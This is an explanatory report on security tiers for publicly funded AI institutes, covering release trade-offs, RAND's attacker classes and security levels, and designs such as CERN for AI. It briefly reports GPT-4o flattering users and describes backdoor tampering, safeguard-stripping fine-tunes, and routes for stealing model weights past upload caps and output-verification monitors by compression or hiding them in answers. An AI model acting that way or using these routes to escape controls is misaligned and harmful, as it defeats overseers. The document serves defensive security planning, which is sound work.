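# Tiered security and access at public AI research institutes

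## What a public AI institute shares and what it may need to protect

A public AI institute is a research organisation that governments fund, wholly or in large part, to build or study artificial intelligence. Some train their own models, while others, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), test models that companies have built. Governments are now considering larger projects. The French presidency's statement *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced the European Future AI Initiative, in which seven countries pool public computing capacity with private investment. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Brundage proposed a "CERN for AI", a civilian project that would merge the efforts of many countries and companies.

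People expect a public AI institute to publish its papers, post its code and let outsiders use what it makes, as other publicly funded science does. This can be risky with AI, because some models can help a person attack computer networks and nobody can take a model back once it is released. One response is to divide the institute into tiers, each with its own rules on security, admission and release. An open tier shares its work by default, and a protected tier restricts it.

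### Why sharing is the default

The plainest reason for a public institute to share its results is that taxpayers paid for them. That gives taxpayers some claim to use the results, which they do not have with a company's private research.

Publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, also lets outsiders look for bugs and biases and check the developer's claims against what the model does. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that some interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, requires the weights. They acknowledge that nobody can repeat the training with the weights alone, because that also takes the data and code. An institute that publishes only the weights therefore provides only some of the scientific benefits of openness.

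One of the two organisations behind that framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), so it stands to gain from the argument. Others with less at stake report similar benefits. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is mostly about the dangers of open-weight models, but it notes that some of the institute's own safety research depends on them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent groups do safety research on a system close to the best available at the time.

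The last reason is that others can build on the work. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new examples, takes far less money and skill than training one from scratch, so a start-up or university department can adapt a model it could never have made. The *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) favors open-weight models for physicists because they cost less and because a university can run them on its own machines, without sending data to a company.

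However, a small laboratory that is allowed to download a large model may lack the means to run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, takes at least eight high-end chips, or about $200,000 before the cost of servers. A public institute with its own computing site can offer both the model and the computing power to run it.

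### Five assets and what could go wrong with each

Someone may steal or tamper with an institute's assets, or the institute may itself publish something that turns out to help attackers. Theft and publication both give outsiders a copy, but a thief may be the only outsider who has one, whereas publication reaches attackers and defenders alike.

| Asset | What it is | Chief worry |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers of a trained model; whoever copies them can run and alter it | Theft and tampering; publication too, if the model has dangerous abilities |
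| Algorithmic insights | Knowledge of how to train or run models better | Leaks through papers, code and people |
| Training data | The text, images and other material a model learns from | Tampering; publication, if the data are private or hazardous |
| Dangerous-capability test sets | Tasks that measure whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack | Publication |
| Findings about software flaws | Descriptions of weaknesses in programs that people use | Theft, or publication before users have the repair |

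Weights matter most because they hold nearly all of a model's value in one file, and because anyone who has them can avoid the controls a company can apply on its own servers, such as filtering requests, watching for abuse and banning users. Safeguards inside the model are not much harder to get around. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable such safeguards. Tampering is a less visible risk. An attacker who can alter the weights might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input triggers it, and the institute would then distribute the altered model under its own name.

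Algorithmic insights are harder to protect than weights because researchers remember them and take them along when they change jobs. Brundage suggests dividing the insights among teams so that no single person can leak them all, but admits that this may be too restrictive for a research culture. At a public institute, insights ordinarily get out through published papers, and publishing them is the institute's purpose. The risk is also more diffuse than with weights, since a better training method makes many later models cheaper or stronger, and most of those models are harmless.

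Anyone who slips material into a model's training data can shape what the model learns. Developers find it hard to remove knowledge from a model after training, so some filter hazardous material out of the data first. The evidence on filtering is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which it sharply reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, and another, on OpenAI's gpt-oss, in which it did not work. If an institute keeps the documents it filters out, it also creates a well-sorted collection of hazardous material.

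A test set loses its value once it is public, because later models may learn the answers in training and score well without having the ability being tested. Some tasks with worked solutions could also serve as instructions for causing harm. An institute can still report useful results without publishing the tasks. AISI, for example, describes the difficulty levels of its 70 short cyber tasks and gives the models' scores.

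Timing is hardest to decide for software flaws, because users need to hear about a flaw in order to fix it, and attackers read the same notices. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, includes an experiment from October 2026 with the open-weight model GLM 5.3. The model built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Publishing a fix without describing the flaw therefore no longer gives much protection in the days before users install it.

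### Why a model is unlike a warhead or a pathogen

A state can tell that it has lost a warhead by counting its stock. Pathogens are more like AI because a stolen sample can multiply, but a thief still has to carry living material out of a building, keep it alive and know how to grow it.

Model weights are a list of numbers. The weights of DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model, take up about 1.3 terabytes according to Solaiman and colleagues, which is small enough for an ordinary portable drive. Copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal a theft.

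A developer also cannot recall model weights once they are released, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it, but the copies people had already downloaded would have kept working.

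However, the largest models run only on expensive hardware, often in commercial data centres. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, notes in its report on open weights that legal measures such as takedown requests have more effect there. Tse and colleagues likewise expect the misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But the hardware barrier does not last. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the best models from a year or less before.

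### Two ways to be wrong

Any rule for sorting work into tiers will restrict some harmless work and release some harmful work. Tightening the rule prevents more harmful releases, but at the same time restricts more harmless work.

An institute that wrongly withholds a model can release it later, but it cannot undo a wrong release. This is the best argument for caution, but it is easy to overuse. The harm from withholding builds up every month and is nearly invisible, such as start-ups that are never founded and errors that outsiders never get the chance to catch. A director who releases something harmful will answer for it in public, while hardly anyone will ask about a paper that never appeared, so an institute's incentives probably lead it to withhold too much.

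Whether to release or withhold a piece of work depends on three quantities: the chance *p* that releasing it does serious harm, the size *H* of that harm, and the public's loss *L* if the work is harmless but withheld. Withholding is better when *p* × *H* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*. If *H* is 99 times *L*, withholding is better whenever the chance of harm is above one in a hundred. But nobody can measure *H* well, and a large enough guess can be used to justify withholding anything.

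NTIA tries to make that guess more rigorous by counting only marginal risk, the harm a release would add beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and existing open-weight models. The agency says this does not excuse releasing an unsafe model merely because an equally unsafe one is already out. It also acknowledges that most evidence about what models can do comes from models that developers have already released, so the best evidence about a new one may arrive too late to use.

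*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding access model by model, sharing models that developers have shown to be safe and restricting those that pose a credible threat of misuse. The principle is reasonable, but it leaves open who has to demonstrate what. A rule that requires proof of safety before any release will restrict far more models than one that requires evidence of a threat before any restriction.

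### Guarding, using and publishing

A public AI institute can decide separately how well to guard an asset, who may use it, and what to publish, though people arguing about openness often treat these as a single decision.

Access to a model's weights, use of the model, and information about how it works can be controlled separately. Companies that run commercial chatbots guard the weights closely, let many millions of people use the models, and publish little about how they work. A public institute might also keep the weights to itself but describe its training methods in full. Or it could let only vetted researchers study the weights, which NTIA lists among the options between open and closed. Even a model that anyone can download needs protection against tampering, since researchers who unknowingly work on an altered copy may publish false results.

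Brundage argues that keeping weights secret is the same as keeping them secure, but that keeping a whole project secret does not make it secure. A secretive project loses the outside criticism that would expose its weak points, and other countries may see it as an attempt to race ahead. This argument seems right for an institute's rules, governance and security design, but it is less persuasive for details such as an unpatched vulnerability in the institute's own network.

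### How far open models trail in late 2026

The strongest models are private. How far the open-weight ones trail depends on who measures and how.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each leading open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available private model had reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An Epoch AI analysis from May put the average lag for 2026 at four months.

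The estimated lag is longer for hacking, which matters more for decisions about protection. AISI found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, and Epoch AI found one of six to seven months in October. The estimates differ partly because the methods differ. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind across a range of tests, while on AISI's short cyber tasks it matched a model released five months earlier.

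It is not clear that the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, and it has since narrowed on AISI's tests, but Epoch AI's general estimate rose from about three months in October 2025 to four the following May. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the gap to the private frontier is longer than any of these figures.

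The gap between open and private models roughly indicates what a public institute would change by releasing a model. A model no stronger than Kimi K3.1 Pro would add little to what anyone can already download. A model as capable as the best private ones would make new abilities widely available some months early, when AISI wants defenders to be preparing. The gap also affects how long protection stays useful.

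### An invented institute

A hypothetical publicly funded institute has 500 researchers from twelve countries, a single computing site, and three programmes whose assets have little in common.

The interpretability programme studies open-weight models that other organisations have released, so a thief would gain nothing by stealing the weights. Tampering could still spoil the research, and occasionally a finding may be harmful as well as useful. For example, knowing which part of a model produces its refusals could help someone remove them. Nearly everything else the programme produces is ordinary science that loses value if it isn't shared.

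The second programme is training a general model with one trillion parameters, or weights. The finished file will take up one terabyte at one byte per weight, or two terabytes at two bytes, so an employee could carry it out on a drive in a coat pocket. The weights are the asset that universities and start-ups in the twelve countries most want, and a thief would most want them too. The programme also holds training data and algorithmic insights. Nobody at the institute yet knows how capable the model will be, or can therefore say which of the two errors is the more immediate danger.

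The cyber-defence programme looks for flaws in widely used software and keeps a test set for measuring how well models can attack computer networks. Its purpose is to get repairs to the public, but its researchers know how to break into other people's computers from the day they find a flaw until users install the repair.

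## Estimating who might steal model weights and what would stop them

How well an institute should guard its models depends on who is likely to try to steal them. Multi-factor logins and a locked server room will stop a hobbyist, but a foreign intelligence service can bribe a technician, tamper with equipment before it arrives, or use software flaws that nobody else knows about. Companies and security specialists now mostly discuss the problem using a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. The report sorts attackers into five classes and describes a security level to match each.

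### Five classes of attacker

RAND's attacker classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), describe what an attacker can put into a single operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited training, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 |
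| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | State group on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, with state resources | $10 million |
| OC5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion |

The budgets cover only the operation itself. A state can reuse tools and access it has spent decades building, so an attack that looks expensive to an outsider may cost the state little. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a laboratory can face one even if it is no state's first priority.

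Insiders are hard to place on the scale because a disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but already has access to the systems. RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same. The hypothetical institute has 500 researchers, so it employs potential OC3 attackers from the first day, even if no foreign government is interested in its models.

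RAND also assumes that a state attacker is foreign and works in secret. It warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services operate against domestic organisations. This matters for an institute with twelve member countries, because the host country could obtain weights that the other eleven cannot.

RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine families. Some are digital: running hostile code on the institute's machines, stealing passwords, breaking the access control system, or bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. The other families are exploiting weaknesses specific to AI software, eavesdropping and reaching into isolated networks, physically breaking in, compromising suppliers, and recruiting or coercing staff. Eight of the methods are probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5 attackers. Because a thief needs only one way in,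 strong defenses against one family do not make up for weak defenses against another.

AI has probably made the 2024 attacker budgets out of date. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, 2026 testimony from an industry group, reports that AI agents can now perform complex hacking tasks on their own. Each working attack in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment cost about as much as an OC1 attacker's whole budget. Attacking a browser is very different from stealing a laboratory's weights, but a small budget now buys more skilled work than it did in 2024. RAND nevertheless reprinted the definitions unchanged in July 2026. It seems safer to classify attackers by what they can do, and to assume that one person with good AI agents may belong one class higher than their budget suggests.

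### What each security level adds

Each security level, SL1 to SL5, should stop the attacker class with the same number, OC1 to OC5, and includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND is less confident about SL5 than about SL3. It writes that an SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

SL1 consists of ordinary good practice, such as updated software, multi-factor logins, a cloud provider's standard protections and a record of who opened which files. At SL2, the organisation keeps weights only on servers, encrypts them, tracks every copy and brings in outside reviewers. SL2 does not address insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks.

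SL3 reduces the number of ways to reach the weights. The organisation stores them centrally on dedicated machines and gives fewer people access to them. Those people work through a hardened interface, which lets them use the model but makes it difficult to copy. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, and the organisation runs an insider programme to look for warning signs among staff. It also uses two independent layers of security, so that a single failure does not expose the weights.

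RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND partly addresses this disagreement by arguing that better interfaces make the number matter less, because someone who can only query the model is less dangerous than someone who can open the weights file.

From SL4 upward, the defender must assume that the attacker knows of many software flaws the defender hasn't discovered, so the critical protections move into hardware. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the storage system, and confidential computing (explained below) protects the weights while the model runs. SL4 also requires more guards, a ban on phones and other devices near the machines, and four independent layers of security. At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection,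 except when the model is serving users. Everyone who enters is supervised, only a few highly trusted suppliers may provide software and hardware, and the number of security layers rises to eight.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved. No hardware could serve a model to outside users at that level, some of the measures would take years, and RAND expected that the national security agencies would have to help. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

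The scale also covers only theft. RAND left out tampering, training data and source code, and it sees no point in securing copies of a model that anyone can download. The scale is therefore of little help to the institute's interpretability programme, where the main concern is tampering.

### Preparing for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make the top level, SL5, achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026. The draft covers only what an organisation must begin years ahead, such as work on buildings, chips, suppliers and staff programmes. The Task Force wants a laboratory that has prepared to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

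The design puts one protected network inside another. Staff do most of their work on the outer network, which has no connection to the internet. This network contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the few programs that need direct access to them. Each enclave must fit in a single building.

The rules for the site come from the US government's standards for rooms that hold classified information. They require unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against stray radio signals, double-door entrances and a ban on wireless devices. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. The government wrote those standards for offices and document stores, whereas an AI site is a computing centre with heavy power and cooling equipment, so Thiergart and colleagues expect that the standards will need updating.

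They also note that private organisations may need a government's help, mainly to vet staff, but also for certified encryption devices and trusted chip factories. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the RAND study, proposes a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, facilities and personnel systems. A public institute may get government help more easily than a company would, though twelve governments would first have to agree on whose rules to follow.

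Some of the difficulties are scientific. Nobody has a reliable way to screen incoming data for material designed to corrupt a model, and the task force does not know whether any long-distance link between sites can withstand attacks by the strongest states.

RAND advises organisations to get one level working properly before starting the next, but to begin the slowest measures early if they may need them. An institute that might one day want SL5 should therefore consider that level's requirements when designing its building, even if it opens at SL2.

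### Protecting weights while the model runs

Encryption protects a file in storage or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before calculating with them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights inside an isolated part of the processor, where the server's other software cannot read them. The chip can also send a remote computer proof of which software it is running, and that computer releases the decryption key only if the software is on an approved list.

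RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in the hardware. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, so the AI chip is not secure on its own. Chipmakers also do not design against physical attacks, which an SL5 attacker might well attempt. Current products cannot prevent someone from combining permitted operations in a way that leaks data.

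One possible remedy is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip does not have to trust the main processor. Another is to run only a small set of programs that staff have checked for leaks, both individually and in combination. The second option is more realistic for an institute with one computing site, because new chip features take years to develop and the institute is too small a customer to have much influence over them. However, researchers would lose flexibility.

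### How long a terabyte takes to leave

At one byte per weight, the institute's trillion-parameter model is a file of one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours, so a thief could copy the whole model overnight, while staff were away.

Suppose instead that hardware lets no more than 10 gigabytes leave each day. The same theft then takes 100 days. Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) explains that such a cap is appealing because it is simple to enforce and holds even if the attacker completely controls the servers. But if the attacker can compress the file to a quarter of its size, the theft takes only 25 days.

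Assuming fourfold compression may underestimate how much a thief could shrink the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could compress weights by 16 to 100 times. A thief can compress a model more than someone who needs to run it immediately, because the thief can repair a damaged copy later with further training. The researchers measure compression from two bytes per weight, so the institute's model would shrink from two terabytes to between 20 and 125 gigabytes.

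They also give a simple formula for the thief's chance of success. If staff have the same chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, and the theft takes *T* days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The last column of this table assumes *p* is 1%.

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time under the cap | Chance of finishing unnoticed under the cap |
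|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original file | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 100 days | 37% |
| Fourfold compression | 250 GB | 33 minutes | 25 days | 78% |
| Brown and colleagues, 16 times | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 12.5 days | 88% |
| Brown and colleagues, 100 times | 20 GB | Under 3 minutes | 2 days | 98% |

These are worst cases, since they assume the thief uses the entire daily allowance. The compression figures are also uncertain. The 16-fold result comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which lost only 1.6% of its accuracy on a general knowledge test. The most extreme figures are based on how closely a larger model's compressed weights matched the originals, not on how well the model performed after repair. But larger models seemed easier to compress, which would increase the risk for an institute protecting a trillion parameters.

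If the 100-fold figure is right, the institute would have to lower its cap to 200 megabytes a day to make the theft take 100 days again. It could also raise its daily chance of detecting the theft from 1% to 5%, which would cut the thief's chance of completing the 25-day theft from 78% to 28%.

A thief might try to hide the weights inside the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence in which a separate server checks whether the model would have produced each answer. The paper estimates that this would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200 days, although the tests covered only models of up to 30 billion parameters.

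They also point out that a model may lose its value before a slow theft is complete. By Raschka's measure, open-weight models trail the best private ones by about three months. If the institute's model matched the best private models when the theft began, then 100 days later the thief would have a model that anyone could nearly match with a free download. This is less reassuring for hacking ability, where the lag is longer.

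A daily cap on outbound data protects only large files, and only from theft over a network. It does not stop an employee from carrying out a drive, so the higher levels also ban devices and forbid anyone to be in the server room alone. A model with seven billion parameters, at one byte each, would fit within a single day's allowance. So would everything the cyber-defence programme is meant to protect, because the description of a software flaw is no longer than an email.

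### What a cap does to research

RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps. Some thought them extremely useful with almost no side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The harm depends on what the researchers do.

Even the 200-megabyte cap will hardly affect people who only read the model's answers. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user generates ten pages of text a day. At about three kilobytes a page, 500 researchers would need a total of 15 megabytes a day. Automated tests use more. A run of 10,000 answers, each about three pages long, comes to roughly 100 megabytes.

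Studying the inside of the model involves much more data. Suppose the model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers, at two bytes each, for every token (a word or part of a word) it reads. A full record of one token takes up two megabytes, so 5,000 tokens, or about seven pages of text, would use up the whole 10 gigabytes. Under the 200-megabyte cap, researchers could take out the record of one short paragraph a day. They could send a partner university a copy of the weights from partway through training only on an encrypted drive.

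The obvious solution is to do this work inside the enclave and take out only the results, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend. But they also forbid interactive coding there, so staff would have to test and sign every program before it runs. Researchers who normally change a line of code, look at the result and change it again would probably find this a bigger burden than the cap. Training one model across several sites may also become impossible, but the institute avoids this problem by having a single site.

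Shorter outputs would make a tighter cap easier to work under. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, reduced answers to about 3% of their original size by asking the model for a concise version and then compressing it. They also had a small model ask a large one ten yes-or-no questions, so that only ten bits had to cross the boundary. This closed 23% to 72% of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. But the small model often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so only part of the improvement came from the ten bits. Shortened answers also don't help researchers who need to see exactly what the model wrote.

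### How organisations use the scale in 2026

RAND extended the scale in July 2026 with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The original levels, which cover weights, are now called WSL1 to WSL5, although most people still write SL. Five new levels, ISL1 to ISL5, cover algorithmic insights. An organisation can choose a different level for each, such as WSL4 with ISL2. This suits a public institute that wants to guard its weights but publish its methods, since ISL4 and ISL5 could restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

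Others have built the levels into their own guidance. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points developers to RAND's mapping of the levels onto existing US government standards. SL3, for instance, includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, so an auditor can work through a familiar list.

Companies' own security claims are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's framework, which promises security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for models that could give certain kinds of help with weapons of mass destruction. The company says this refers to RAND's goals and principles, not its specific measures. RAND allows for this, since it never intended its lists as a compliance standard. But it is much harder for an auditor to check whether a company would "likely thwart" a professional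 hacker than whether it keeps weights off laptops.

In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a leader of the SL5 Task Force says laboratories do not publish the security level they have reached. She adds that some developers still keep weights on their own laptops, though she expects the practice to decline. Keeping weights on laptops falls short of RAND's list for SL2.

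The security levels provide only requirements. Another RAND study, which examined how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security rules, concludes that requirements work only alongside capable leadership, compliance checks and ways to enforce them.

### Expert judgement and measured break-ins

The most serious objection to the scale is that it rests on judgment rather than break-in rates. RAND interviewed 32 experts, asked them how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, and revised the scores and the lists of measures with their help. Most commented on fewer than half of the attacks. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, so they knew the systems well but also had an interest in how much security would cost. No data show that weights are stolen less often from SL3 systems than from SL2 systems, or how much less often.

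RAND replies that counting known break-ins would be worse, because the most capable attackers often stay hidden for years. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based on detected attacks would therefore make the strongest attackers look rarer and weaker than they are. RAND still looked for a real case of each attack and rejected any expert's claim that known cases contradicted.

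There is good reason not to rely on break-in counts alone, but that does not show that the experts guessed right. The lower levels are fairly trustworthy because the experts agreed about them and attacks by criminals and amateurs leave plenty of evidence. SL4 and SL5 are closer to informed hypotheses. More recent work does not resolve this uncertainty. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* scores the gap between attack and defence numerically, but the scores still come from experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) offers nine models of how AI could help attackers, but these do not measure how often a given defence fails.

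An institute can at least measure its own defences. RAND's SL4 includes repeated test attempts to steal the weights, and the SL5 draft also requires such tests. The institute could replace the weights with a worthless file of the same size and hire a team to try to remove it unnoticed. If staff noticed three out of ten attempts, each lasting 25 days, their daily chance of noticing would be about 1.4%. The director could use that figure in the formula above instead of a guess. Staff would probably be less likely to notice an intelligence service, which is better at hiding than any team the institute could hire.

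## Choosing how many tiers to have and how to separate them

Researchers at an institute work on many files at once, in shared offices and on shared machines, so in practice the founders have to group the work into a few tiers rather than choose a separate security level for every file. With more tiers, the rules can fit each project more closely, but more work has to cross from one tier to another.

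A boundary between tiers can separate people, buildings, networks or computers. Separating only some of these leaves gaps. Two teams with separate networks can still share an algorithmic insight over lunch. A team in a locked building may still run its programs on a computer that outsiders also use, where a flaw in the operating system could let them read the team's files.

Each boundary also needs transfer rules in both directions, because incoming software can contain malicious code and outgoing results can contain secrets. Two tiers share one boundary and need two sets of rules. Three tiers need six sets if work can pass directly between any two of them.

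### One open tier

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a single open tier by law. Its 1953 convention rules out work for military requirements and obliges the organisation to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. This openness makes collaboration easy. About 170 computing centres in more than 40 countries help to process data from CERN's main accelerator, and it isn't a problem that each of them holds copies. If the data were the weights of a dangerous model, a thief could try to steal them from any of these centres.

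CERN's convention sets no deadline for publication, and the experiments at its main accelerator begin releasing their data about five years after collecting them. An AI institute with the same publication clause could therefore delay describing a software flaw until users had the fix. It would find it much harder to justify keeping a model's weights secret indefinitely, at least if the weights count as a research result. Every member state must accept an amendment to the convention in writing, so an institute that copied the clause might have to persuade all its governments before it could lawfully withhold a model it had already trained. CERN has little need for an exception that allows withholding because its collision data are of little use to an attacker.

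The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), launched on 2 December 2026, is also committed to open science. According to the French presidency's launch statement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), private partners including the chipmaker AMD have committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers, equivalent to about 11,400 AI chips running day and night.

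That is enough computing power to make security a practical concern. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a reasonable rate for a 2023-generation chip during training, a year's allowance is about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 proposal by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for a much larger European laboratory, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10^25, roughly a fourteenth as much. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, but training methods have also improved, so the same number of operations now produces a better model. EFAI will probably divide its allowance among many projects, though it could use most of it to train one large model.

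EFAI does not appear to have published a security plan as of early December 2026. It may still be preparing one, since operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. *Frontier AI initiative*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, discusses what seems to be an earlier version of the same project. It urges the founders to prepare security for sensitive research before the launch, and to do security-sensitive and dual-use work in-house. In February 2026, MLex reported that the location was still undecided and that the research might include AI agents.

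The choice of computers matters as much as the choice of building. If EFAI trains a sensitive model on Europe's public supercomputers, the model's weights will be stored on machines that other organisations run and that start-ups and other outsiders already use. An open institute that relied on these machines and later wanted a protected tier would need new computers as well as new rules.

### Two tiers in the CERN for AI proposal

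The Centre for Future Generations published *CERN for AI* in 2024 as a plan for a European institute costing €30–35 billion over its first three years. Juijn and colleagues propose two tiers. The lower one, at SL1 to SL2, would hold most of the research, including interpretability and practical applications, and private companies could take part. The upper one, at SL3 to SL4, would hold three kinds of work:

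- models whose abilities pass risk thresholds that the institute sets;
- defensive programmes that handle sensitive information, such as automated cybersecurity, intelligence gathering and spotting disinformation;
- a unit for risk assessment, information sharing and disclosure, which the authors call RAID.

RAID would collect reports of AI threats from companies and other outsiders, test advanced models and warn the governments concerned. It would pass a report of an AI-assisted cyberattack to the EU's cybersecurity agency, for example, but keep responsibility for dangers specific to AI, such as models that deceive their users. Juijn and colleagues want RAID to be independent of regulators, so that companies can report problems without fear of punishment.

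A company might still hesitate because the institute would build its own models, so a report describing a weakness in the company's model would go to an organisation that employs the company's competitors. RAID would also fit poorly alongside the institute's weights, because it needs frequent contact with outsiders and the weights should be kept as isolated as possible. Putting both in the upper tier is reasonable only if they have separate staff and networks, so that someone who breaks into one does not reach the other.

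The proposal would put staff in one hub and most of the hardware on one to five computing campuses. This split is meant to help with recruitment and electricity supply, not to separate the tiers, which would presumably share the hub. The security boundary between them would then depend more on access rights, networks and staff checks than on buildings.

Some people in the lower tier would also use models from the upper tier. Juijn and colleagues suggest giving companies access to closed models through an API, an interface that returns answers to requests without releasing the weights. The API is probably the most exposed part of the design. Shutting it down would make the weights safer, but companies could no longer use models their taxes helped pay for.

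Governments that want upper-tier research would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards themselves. This condition is important for an international institute because if it guards a model at SL4 and a member government stores a copy at SL2, a thief will target the government's copy.

A follow-up, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), divides the research into two tracks. In the first, modelled on agencies such as DARPA, the American defence research agency, programme directors choose a goal and have wide freedom to work towards it with universities and companies. The second consists of in-house teams, whose close collaboration Petropoulos and colleagues consider essential for managing security and combining new ideas quickly.

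An in-house project may belong in the lower tier and a distributed one in the upper tier, because the two divisions serve different purposes. For example, an in-house team may study how models represent grammar, which needs no protection, while a university with outside funding may discover a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards. The founders therefore need a way to bring a distributed project in-house when it becomes sensitive. They should settle this in the funding contract, because a university may refuse once its researchers have a result they want to publish.

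### Secure environments within a larger programme

Some programmes keep a common system for applications and support but do sensitive work in separate computing environments. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers access to computers, data and models. Most of it is open. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead a smaller track, NAIRR Secure, for research that needs privacy and security protections.

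This arrangement is attractive because the secure track can use facilities that already exist. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a set of protections called CITADEL allows approved projects to analyse private health records on supercomputers built for open science, so the laboratory doesn't have to buy a separate one for occasional sensitive work.

However, most people who misuse health records are careless or curious insiders, or criminals. Software separation is weaker against a state, which may know of a flaw in the shared operating system that lets any ordinary user into the secure project. A hospital study usually needs to release only a few averages, while a model's developers may need to move terabytes between storage and thousands of chips. A track like NAIRR Secure would therefore suit private training data better than the weights of an institute's most dangerous model.

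The Genesis Mission, which President Trump began by executive order in November 2025, is an effort to apply AI to science at the US Department of Energy and its 17 national laboratories. Its computing platform has three environments: open, restricted and classified. The executive order requires the platform to meet federal standards for classification, supply chains and cybersecurity. It also requires the Energy Secretary to vet users and to apply uniform rules on data access and export control to outside partners.

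These terms are easier to audit than a promise to stop a certain kind of attacker, because an auditor can check a federal standard item by item. But the order has no equivalent of RAND's levels, so a laboratory could comply with every standard and still not know whether a well-funded intelligence service would get in.

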